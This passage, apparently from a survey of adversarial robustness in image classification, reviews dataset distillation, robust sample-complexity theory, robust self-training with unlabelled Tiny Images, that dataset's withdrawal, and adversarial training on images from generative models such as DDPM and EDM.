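| MAT, 4/255 | 10 | 53.0 ± 0.8% | 11.9 ± 0.8% |
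| MAT, 4/255 | 50 | 62.9 ± 0.8% | 10.7 ± 1.0% |
| C²R, 2/255 | 1 | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| C²R, 2/255 | 10 | 48.3% | 29.1% |
| C²R, 2/255 | 50 | 64.7% | 27.0% |

A classifier that labels every image "frog" has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any budget, and MAT is barely above that with 50 images per class. MAT beats the other distillation methods that Lai and colleagues tested, but the best of those reached only 4.3% with 50 images per class, which is worse than a constant prediction. On CIFAR-100, where a constant prediction gets 1%, MAT had 4.0% to 4.5% robust accuracy, and C²R had 8.1% to 12.6% at its smaller budget.

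Adding more images improved clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy. MAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 27 points when the dataset grew from 1 to 50 images per class, while its robust accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

The evidence from stronger attacks is weak for both methods. Lai and colleagues report that MAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.3% under PGD to 12.2% under AutoAttack. But an ordinary distillation method's accuracy rose from 6.5% to 8.2% in the same test, although AutoAttack should be stronger. The description of the test also gives the number of images per class as both 1 and 10, and the PGD figures match the results for 1.

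With 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, C²R's accuracy was 29.1% under PGD and 28.2% under single-step FGSM. The difference is small, but it suggests that PGD, a multi-step attack, didn't find the worst perturbations. Li and colleagues also list AutoAttack but cite a different method with a similar name, so any results labelled AutoAttack may not come from the standard test.

MAT's robustness transferred only partly to other networks. Lai and colleagues used a three-block convolutional network to make a set with one image per class. Training on this set gave a robust accuracy of 14.3% on the same type of network, 11.8% on AlexNet, 7.1% on ResNet-18 and 5.2% on VGG11. Ordinary distillation gave lower robust accuracy on the last three, at 7.5%, 2.1% and 2.3%.

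Li and colleagues also compared C²R on larger images with MTT, the ordinary distillation method on which trajectory matching is based. They used six ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. With 10 images per class, C²R had higher accuracy under PGD at 2/255 on every subset, by 1.4 to 4.6 points, but lower clean accuracy, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The MTT results are all multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit a single run on 500 test images. With so few images, a gap of 2 or 3 points on one subset could easily be chance, but C²R's higher PGD accuracy on all six suggests that it improves robustness slightly.

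## Adding real images that have no labels

Perturbed and rewritten copies of CIFAR-10 images all come from the same 50,000 photographs, and robust overfitting suggests that these are too few. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network whose robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images (47%) than on training images. They also proved that, for one simple kind of data, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. Labelling photographs by hand is expensive, so several teams then tested whether extra unlabelled images help.

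### Why robustness can need more data

The model of Schmidt and colleagues has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x has d coordinates and equals yμ plus random noise, where μ is a fixed vector of length √d. The coordinates of μ are therefore about 1 in size, while the noise has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). The learner can estimate the unknown μ by averaging y · x over n labelled examples. It then uses this average as a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w · x.

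For ordinary accuracy of 99%, a single example is enough. For 99% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the learner needs

n ≥ a constant × ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing when n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates, d.

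A numerical example shows where the √d comes from. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every coordinate of μ be +1 or −1. With one training example, each weight is ±1 plus noise of size 5, so w is mostly noise. On a clean test point from class +1, most of this noise cancels across the coordinates. The score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the prediction is almost never wrong.

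Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 40,700. With ε = 0.4, the score falls by about 16,300, which is usually enough to change the label. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and the sum of the absolute weights to about 11,700. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 4,700, which does not change the label.

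The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values does not. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, which may explain why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

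### How unlabelled examples can close the gap

In the numerical example, the classifier trained on one labelled example is almost always right on clean data. It can therefore label another 25 examples, and their average will be about as good as with true labels. A pseudo-label is a label that a trained classifier assigns.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proved that one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for 99% robust accuracy in this model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for a first classifier that may be wrong up to a third of the time. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the average is roughly μ/3 plus noise. μ/3 points the same way as μ, and only the direction of w affects the predictions. Carmon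 and colleagues' bound for unlabelled examples is 72 times their bound for labelled ones, but this factor doesn't grow with d.

The benefit extends beyond this model. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) proved that robust learning can need arbitrarily fewer labels than earlier methods if it has as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones. Ordinary learning has no such gap in the same worst-case setting.

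### A problem that needs exponentially many examples

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem with a much larger gap. Each example has d − 1 large inputs, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny input. A table with no pattern assigns a label to every combination of the large inputs, and the tiny input always has the same sign as the label.

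An ordinary classifier can always get the label right by using the tiny input. But an attacker can set that input to zero, so a robust classifier has to use the table, and a learner can't infer the table's unseen entries from the ones it has seen. With 17 inputs, the table has 65,536 entries. A training set of 1,000 examples covers at most 1.5% of them, which limits robust accuracy to about 51% on average, although a classifier that contained the whole table would reach 100%. Each additional input doubles the number of examples needed. The ordinary classifier would produce perfect pseudo-labels, but the learner would still need the same number of examples.

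Prach and Lampert then looked for milder signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They used networks whose output can't change by more than the input does, which let them prove that a prediction withstands every perturbation within a budget. At a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points to the accuracy they could prove. They kept total training computation fixed, so the gain came from the data. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

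Prach and Lampert also split the images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 of the 3,072 components contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them had only 43% test accuracy. Without the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variance remains, yet an ordinary network reached 85%. When they kept the first 16 components and everything after the 512th, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy only 35%. The low-variance components therefore act as useful but non-robust features.

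### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on photographs. Their source was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures that its creators had gathered by entering keywords into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Their method, robust self-training, works as follows:

1. Train a WRN-28-10 on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images without any attack. This classifier had 96.0% clean accuracy.
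2. Train a second classifier to select relevant images. It has eleven classes: the ten in CIFAR-10 and a "none of these" class, for which the training examples are a million random Tiny Images with keywords that don't occur in CIFAR-10.
3. Remove every Tiny Image that closely resembles a CIFAR-10 test image. From the rest, take the 50,000 images that the second classifier most confidently assigns to each of the ten classes, or 500,000 in total.
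4. Give each selected image a pseudo-label with the first classifier.
5. Train a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES (β = 6) on both sets. Each batch contains 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images, so one labelled image counts as much as ten pseudo-labelled ones.

The first classifier needs no robustness because it only ever labels clean images. Ordinary training suits it better, since it gives more accurate labels.

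The table gives the results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from several PGD attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The ± values are half the range over three runs.

| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial pretraining | Labelled ImageNet images | 87.1% | 57.4% |
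| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7 ± 0.1% | 62.5 ± 0.1% |

These were leading results in 2019, before AutoAttack existed, and later networks have done much better.

The published TRADES network was a slightly larger WRN-34-10. When Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with the TRADES settings and stopped training at the best point, it had 84.5% clean and 54.1% robust accuracy. In this closer comparison, the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by about 8 points and clean accuracy by about 5. They also prevented robust overfitting.

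A stronger attack might shrink the 8-point gain. The team also ran a second experiment that doesn't depend on attacks. They trained networks to withstand random noise and classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies, which allows a statistical guarantee. Adding the unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6 ± 0.4% to 63.8 ± 0.5%.

Altering the original images more heavily did not improve robustness as much as adding new ones. Cutout gave 51.2% robust accuracy and AutoAugment, a set of learned image transformations, gave 47.4%, both without early stopping. Pseudo-labels also contributed to the gain from new images. When Carmon and colleagues used the new images only in the label-free second term of the TRADES loss, robust accuracy was 56.5%, 6 points lower than with pseudo-labels.

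About half of the gain came from the first 100,000 images. Adding only 40,000 gave worse results than adding none, probably because the training settings didn't suit such a small set, so these tests are a poor guide to the benefit of larger sets.

### How few true labels are enough

The SVHN dataset of house numbers comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so pseudo-labels can be compared directly with true ones. At a budget of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues measured 75.3 ± 0.4% robust accuracy without the extra images, 86.0 ± 0.1% with pseudo-labels and 86.4 ± 0.2% with true labels. Almost all of the gain came from the images themselves. This was an easy test, though, since only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

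On CIFAR-10, the team kept the true labels of only some images and moved the rest to the unlabelled set, so the total stayed at 550,000 images. With 8,000 true labels, robust accuracy was at least as high as that of the best network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. With 2,000, it was only about 2 points lower. But the classifier that selected the 500,000 relevant images had learned from all 50,000 labels. Someone with only 2,000 labels would probably select a less relevant set.

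Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself. Their most successful method combines pseudo-labels with a penalty on changes in the network's predictions. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

| Dataset | Labelled images only | Plus unlabelled images | Same images, all labelled |
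|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4,000 labelled, 32,000 unlabelled) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN (1,000 labelled, 60,000 unlabelled) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

They report that the unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave. The share calculated from the accuracies in the table is slightly lower, at 94% on CIFAR-10 (21.6 of 23.0 points) and 91% on SVHN. Their more detailed figures of 97.6% and 97.9% seem to be ratios of the final accuracies, such as 54.1/55.5, which don't account for the accuracy before the images were added. Even so, true labels would have added less than two points.

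### Irrelevant images

Most of the Tiny Images show nothing that belongs to a CIFAR-10 class. In the two-Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues represented irrelevant examples as pure noise and found that they slow learning but do not prevent it. If only a fraction α of the examples is relevant, the learner needs 1/α² times as many in total, or four times as many when half are relevant.

To test this on photographs, they replaced part of their 500,000 images with random Tiny Images. When about 80% of the images still came from the original selection, the set worked nearly as well as the full selection, and at 50% it still gave a clear gain in robust accuracy. In adversarial training, entirely random images gave almost no gain but did no harm. In networks trained to withstand random noise, the extra images made results worse when only 20% or none were relevant. Even the full selection was probably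 only 90% to 95% relevant, and many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

Uesato and colleagues observed harm in adversarial training too. They kept only the Tiny Images whose keywords matched CIFAR-10 classes, ranked them by an ordinary ten-class classifier's confidence, and took the top 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000. The table shows results for a 34-layer WideResNet under MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong label in turn.

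| Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% |

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop at 500,000 to the larger share of irrelevant images. A ten-class classifier has to give every image one of the ten labels, whereas the selection classifier of Carmon and colleagues could reject irrelevant images. The keyword filter may also have left too few images to choose from. Carmon and colleagues counted only about 590,000 Tiny Images with a keyword that occurs in CIFAR-10, so with a similar filter, Uesato and colleagues would have had to accept most of them. The two teams' training methods also differed, so image selection may not explain the whole difference in their results.

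The table also shows that the measured improvement depends on the attack. With 200,000 extra images, the improvement over TRADES was 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted. A much deeper network with 106 layers gained more from the same images and reached 56.3%.

Unlabelled images from another source improve robustness less than images from the original one, even when they are relevant. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, Uesato and colleagues measured 48.6% robust accuracy when the unlabelled images came from their Tiny Images selection, 5.5 points lower than when they came from CIFAR-10.

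### Wrong pseudo-labels

Studies disagree somewhat about how much wrong pseudo-labels matter. Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate by training the labelling classifier on between 500 and 20,000 images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. They think the extra images mainly train the network to classify an image and its perturbed copies the same way, which doesn't require the label to be right. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, with clean accuracy falling by almost 0.8 points for each additional point of label error.

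In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) reach the opposite conclusion. They used 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and up to 46,000 unlabelled ones. They replaced a classifier trained only on the labelled images, whose pseudo-labels were about 73% correct, with two networks that also learn from the unlabelled images. Training rewards the networks for agreeing on the unlabelled images, so that each can correct the other's mistakes. Each network also trains on adversarial examples computed against the other, which keeps the two from becoming identical. Using the two networks raised the share of correct pseudo-labels to between 80% and 90%, and both clean and robust accuracy improved clearly.

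The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhang, Han and colleagues used small networks, which wrong labels may affect more, and their starting error rate was 27%, just above the range in which Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. Better labelling is therefore most useful when true labels are scarce. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the labelling classifier is already 96% accurate on test images, so there is much less to gain.

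### Near-duplicates of test images

CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, so Tiny Images also contains the CIFAR-10 test images. Selecting images without excluding these would put them in the training set, mostly with correct pseudo-labels, and the test would then partly measure memorization.

Carmon and colleagues excluded every image within an ℓ2 distance of 2000/255 of any test image, which corresponds to a typical difference of 36 levels per pixel value. They checked by eye that images beyond this distance looked substantially different. The rule removed about 13.5 million images, probably far more than the number of true copies. But pixel distance is a poor way to detect mirrored or shifted copies, so some of those may have remained. Uesato and colleagues compared images by GIST features, which summarise a picture's overall layout, instead of by raw pixels.

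### Selecting fewer images

Adding 500,000 images also makes training converge more slowly. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, kept only a tenth to a fifth of them, favouring images near the boundary between two classes. Their best method clusters all the images by their internal representations in the second-to-last layer of the labelling classifier, then prefers images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. It would choose an image at distances of 4.0 and 4.1 before one at 2.0 and 6.0. The method also keeps some images far from any boundary, to avoid overfitting to the difficult ones.

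Ghosh and colleagues report nearly the same robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times fewer extra images and a total running time 3 to 4 times shorter. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked after about 100 epochs instead of 200. Preferring images near a boundary is compatible with robust self-training, which keeps the most confidently classified images. Keeping those images removes pictures that belong to no class, and the preference for images near a boundary then selects the most informative of the ones that remain. The same approach can also prune sets of generated images.

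### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In mid-2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took the collection offline after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic labels in it. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the same racial slur, and the collection included sexual photographs taken without consent. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the creators said that they had collected the images automatically, using nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, as categories. They said the images were too numerous and too small for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of all offensive content. They also said that they would not put the collection back online, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

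Robust self-training used the images but not their offensive labels. Anyone who follows the request can no longer repeat the selection, check it for missed copies of test images, or make a better one. Some work has kept using the 500,000 images already selected, including the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ghosh and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has separate, hand-assigned labels and remains in general use. A generative model trained on it can supply new images without any outside collection.

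## Adding images from generative models

When Tiny Images was withdrawn, CIFAR-10 researchers lost their main source of extra images, but they could still generate new ones from the training set. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a generative model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and drew a million new images from it. Adding these to adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 at 8/255 from 54.4% to 60.7%. They released the generated images so that others could avoid using Tiny Images.

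### Diffusion models

As Yagoda and colleagues describe it, training a diffusion model involves gradually adding noise to clean images until only noise remains and teaching a neural network to reverse this process. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. The studies from 2021 used an early diffusion model called DDPM. EDM, from 2022, needs only about 20 sampling steps. The main alternative to diffusion models is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Some generators are class-conditional, which means the user can choose an image's class, such as frog or truck.

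### The procedure

The studies follow nearly the same steps:

1. Train a generative model on the classifier's own training set.
2. Sample new images and store them. A typical CIFAR-10 set has 100,000 per class, or a million in total.
3. Label the images. With a class-conditional generator, the requested class is the label. Otherwise, an ordinarily trained classifier assigns pseudo-labels. The one that Gowal and colleagues used had 95.7% clean accuracy.
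4. If the generator often produces poor images, sample more than necessary and keep those that the ordinary classifier labels most confidently.
5. Fill each training batch with a fixed share α of real images and a share 1 − α of generated ones.
6. Perturb all the images in the batch with PGD against the current network, then update the weights.

The objective is a weighted version of the usual one:

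minimise over θ: α · (average worst-case loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (average worst-case loss on generated images).

An epoch is still 50,000 images, regardless of the size of the generated set. With α = 0.3, 15,000 of these are real and 35,000 are generated. Over 400 epochs with a million generated images, training uses each real image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. Without generated images, it would use each real image 400 times.

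The attack in the last step is still necessary. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need* (2024) found that networks trained on synthetic images, particularly those that had learned from labels, were significantly more vulnerable to adversarial examples than networks trained on real images.

### How a generator can help without new data

The generator is trained only on images that the classifier already has, so it can't add new information about the classes. In the simple Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, it would not help. A generator fitted to one noisy example would produce samples scattered around that example, and averaging them would give the same noisy estimate. Their lower bound covers every algorithm, including one that trains a generator first.

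Photographs must therefore differ from that model in some useful way. One likely difference is that adversarial training uses only part of the information in the training set. An ordinary classifier trained on 50,000 images labels about 96% of new photographs correctly, while a network adversarially trained on the same images can fit their perturbed versions almost perfectly and still fail on half of the perturbed test images. A generator learns from the images differently and can pick up regularities that adversarial training misses. Its samples then expose the classifier to these regularities.

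Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images must be diverse and complementary, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training images without duplicating them. Crops, flips and blends of existing images stay too close to the originals. Generators seemed an unlikely source of better images because researchers widely believed that generated samples lacked diversity and could not replace real data in ordinary training.

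The amount of data used to train the generator still matters. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) tested this on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Adding a million from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The second generator's images contained information that the TinyImageNet training set lacked. That generator may even have trained on some of the test images, because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

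### Sufficient conditions

Gowal and colleagues asked when training on generated images could work as well as training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size, two conditions are sufficient:

- The classifier that assigns the labels is right about every realistic image.
- The generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.

Training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones. For a network with unlimited capacity and computation, two weaker conditions can replace the second:

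- The generator never produces an adversarial example for the labelling classifier. Such an image would have a wrong label and lie within the perturbation budget of a realistic image with the right one, so no network could fit both.
- The generator has some chance, however small, of producing an image close to any realistic one.

Under these weaker conditions, nearly all the generated images could be unrealistic. A network with unlimited capacity would fit those and still learn to classify realistic images correctly, but a small network would use much of its capacity on the unrealistic ones.

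To see whether unrealistic images could help, the team used a very crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they projected the 5,000 training images onto 200 principal components, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the projections, drew 100,000 points from it, and converted these back into images. The generated images are extremely blurry, but a WRN-28-10 trained on them together with the real images had a robust accuracy of 55.4%, 0.93 percentage points higher than with the real images alone.

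This gain came from the best mixture, in which 80% of each batch was real. Every share of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, while smaller shares reduced robust accuracy, as expected for a network of limited size. Ten runs without generated images gave 54.44 ± 0.39%, so the gain is a little more than twice the spread between runs. Choosing the highest of several results, each from the better of two networks, also exaggerates the gain somewhat. The consistent improvement from 50% to 90% is better evidence than the size of the gain. The Gaussian images don't strictly meet the last condition either, because 200 components can't reproduce the fine detail of real photographs.

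Other tests were designed to violate the conditions. When the labelling classifier was only 74.5% accurate, a WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images still reached 58.2% robust accuracy, 2.6 points less than with the 95.7% accurate classifier. With the same change, a larger WRN-70-16 lost 3.8 points. Uesato and colleagues also found that adversarial training tolerates many wrong pseudo-labels.

To test coverage, Gowal and colleagues treated images from BigGAN as the real data. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes, then tested them on new BigGAN images. The WRN-70-16 was 17 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The gap shrank when most of the training images came from BigGAN. A large network can therefore partly make up for a poor generator, as the theory suggests.

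### Four generators compared

The team then compared DDPM with two GANs (BigGAN and StyleGAN2) and with VDVAE, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. To measure how well the samples complemented the training set, they pooled 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images. For each generated image, they found the nearest other image in the feature space of a pretrained network. With an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would be training images, a third test images and a third other generated images.

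The table gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on the best mixture of real images and one million generated ones.

| Generator | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to a generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
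| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.7% |

DDPM came closest to the ideal and gave the largest gain, although StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID, the usual measure of image quality. For comparison, 90% of the blended images made with mixup were nearest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. The nearest-neighbour measure is only a rough guide because it relies on distances in one network's feature space. It also doesn't explain why DDPM helped so much more than StyleGAN2, whose images had almost the same distribution of nearest neighbours.

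The best proportion of real images in the training set depends on the generator. A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.4% robust accuracy, about 4 points more than one trained only on the 50,000 real images, and training on both sets did better still. A network trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.3% on real test images but scored 52 points higher on new BigGAN images, which were much easier to classify and less varied than real photographs.

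The generators ranked differently on clean accuracy. With each generator's best mixture for clean accuracy, the gain was 3.5 points for StyleGAN2, 2.1 for DDPM, 1.3 for BigGAN and zero for VDVAE. The images that most improve clean accuracy may therefore not be the best ones for robustness.

Gowal and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result, 66.1% robust and 88.7% clean accuracy, with a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images. The same type of network had 57.1% robust accuracy without generated images and 63.6% with one million and a shorter schedule. The first million images therefore account for most of the improvement. The remaining 2.5 points came from more images and longer training, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The best network of this type trained with about 500,000 real pictures from Tiny Images had reached 65.9% robust accuracy.

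The gains on other datasets were smaller. On CIFAR-100, a million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 30.0% to 33.5% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.9%. The networks showed no obvious gradient masking, since the black-box Square Attack found almost no adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks had missed.

### When robustness carries over to real images

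A classifier trained on generated images might be robust only on generated images. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much robustness it can lose when it moves to real ones. They call the generator's output a proxy distribution, and they measure a classifier's robustness by the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem is

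| robustness on generated images − robustness on real images | ≤ conditional Wasserstein distance.

The conditional Wasserstein distance is the average distance between generated and real images when each generated image is paired with a real one of the same class to minimize that average. Suppose a generated truck is 0.3 from its real partner and 0.8 from the nearest misclassified input. That input is at most 1.1 from the real truck, and no misclassified input is closer to the real truck than 0.5. Averaging these bounds over all pairs gives the theorem.

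The theorem also helps explain why a generator can be useful without new data. Robustness on real test images is at least the robustness on the training images minus two penalties: the loss from moving to new images from the same source, and the loss from moving from generated images to real ones. With 50,000 real photographs, the second penalty is zero but the first is large. A generator can shrink the first penalty by supplying as many images as needed, but its inaccuracy determines the second. Training on generated images helps when the first penalty falls by more than the second rises.

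The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate from samples, so the team proposed a substitute called ARC. They train a classifier to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbs both, and they repeat this at increasing budgets. Without an attack, even a four-layer network could recognise the images of every generator they tested almost perfectly. Under attack, its accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner when the two kinds of images are close together. ARC is the area between this accuracy curve and the 50% line:

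ARC = the integral over ε from 0 to ∞ of (best accuracy under attack at budget ε − 1/2).

For each of seven generators, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones, then tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. Ranking the generators by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, while the FID ranking was off by an average of 1.7 places. DDPM came first, with an ARC of 0.06 and 53.1% robust accuracy. StyleGAN was second, with 0.32 and 45.0%, and the last generator had 1.55 and 32.4%. Only DDPM images gave higher robust accuracy than the 50,000 real training images, which gave 48.7%.

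The perfect ranking is partly luck, because the three worst generators were within 1.3 points of each other. The theoretical support for ARC is also limited. The team proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC means that a generator is far from the real images, but a small ARC doesn't guarantee that it is close.

Mixing real images with DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6% and its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. Training took twice as long as the baseline because the generated images were added to each batch instead of replacing real ones. With StyleGAN images, robust accuracy was 52.5%, slightly lower than without generated images. Gowal and colleagues had measured a gain of 3.7 points from StyleGAN2, so the benefit of a weaker generator seems to depend on the training recipe. Selecting the images that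 were hardest to tell from real ones added another 0.2 to 0.5 points on average.

Like Carmon and colleagues, the team also measured guaranteed accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. At 2/255, a WRN-28-10 trained with ten million generated images reached 66.2%, 2.4 points more than Carmon and colleagues had reached with 500,000 real images.

### Weight averaging and CutMix

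If a generator can get more out of the training set, simpler changes to the images might too. Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup didn't improve on early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that such changes do help when combined with weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

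θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ.

With τ = 0.999, θ′ is an average over roughly the last thousand steps. The test uses θ′ instead of the latest weights θ.

Averaging works well when the network stays equally good from step to step but makes different mistakes, because it then acts like a vote among many versions of the network. Robust overfitting makes the later versions worse than the earlier ones, which makes the average worse too. CutMix, which replaces part of an image with a patch from another, prevents this decline. On its own, it doesn't raise the best robust accuracy reached during training, but it lets the averaged network keep improving until the end.

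An earlier version of this work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), combined CutMix with a million DDPM images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Neither | CutMix | Generated images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 57.5% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.1% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 64.2% |

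The first two WRN-28-10 results are the most reliable in the table. Each comes from ten runs, with spreads of 0.39 and 0.24 points, so the 3-point gain from CutMix is not due to chance. Generated images gave about twice that gain. When the smaller network was trained with generated images, adding CutMix did not improve its robust accuracy but raised its clean accuracy from 86.0% to 87.3%. With 500,000 real images from Tiny Images, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point and raised the larger network's by 0.7 points. Rebuffi and colleagues think the smaller network lacked the capacity to use so much varied data.

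Wang and colleagues later trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images generated by EDM and tested five kinds of augmentation more elaborate than crops and flips. None did better than crops and flips, and CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points. Augmentation seems to be mainly a substitute for new images.

### A better diffusion model

Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure and replaced DDPM with EDM. For their sets of one million images, they generated five million with a class-conditional model and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they used every generated image. They trained with TRADES at β = 5. The table shows results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

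| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 68.1% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 72.6% | 38.8% |
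| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 70.2% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

The best CIFAR-10 network was the first to exceed 90% clean and 70% robust accuracy without outside images. Its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher than that of the best network trained with DDPM images, which used the same architecture and number of epochs but twice as many generated images. On CIFAR-100, the improvement over the previous best was 8.0 points. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still called the recipe the state of the art.

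Clean accuracy improved about as much as robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-70-16 adversarially trained without generated images had a clean accuracy of about 85%, and the best network here reached 93%. With ordinary training, a WRN-28-10 reaches 96%, so most of the usual loss in clean accuracy has disappeared. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, whereas adding a million DDPM images had not raised it.

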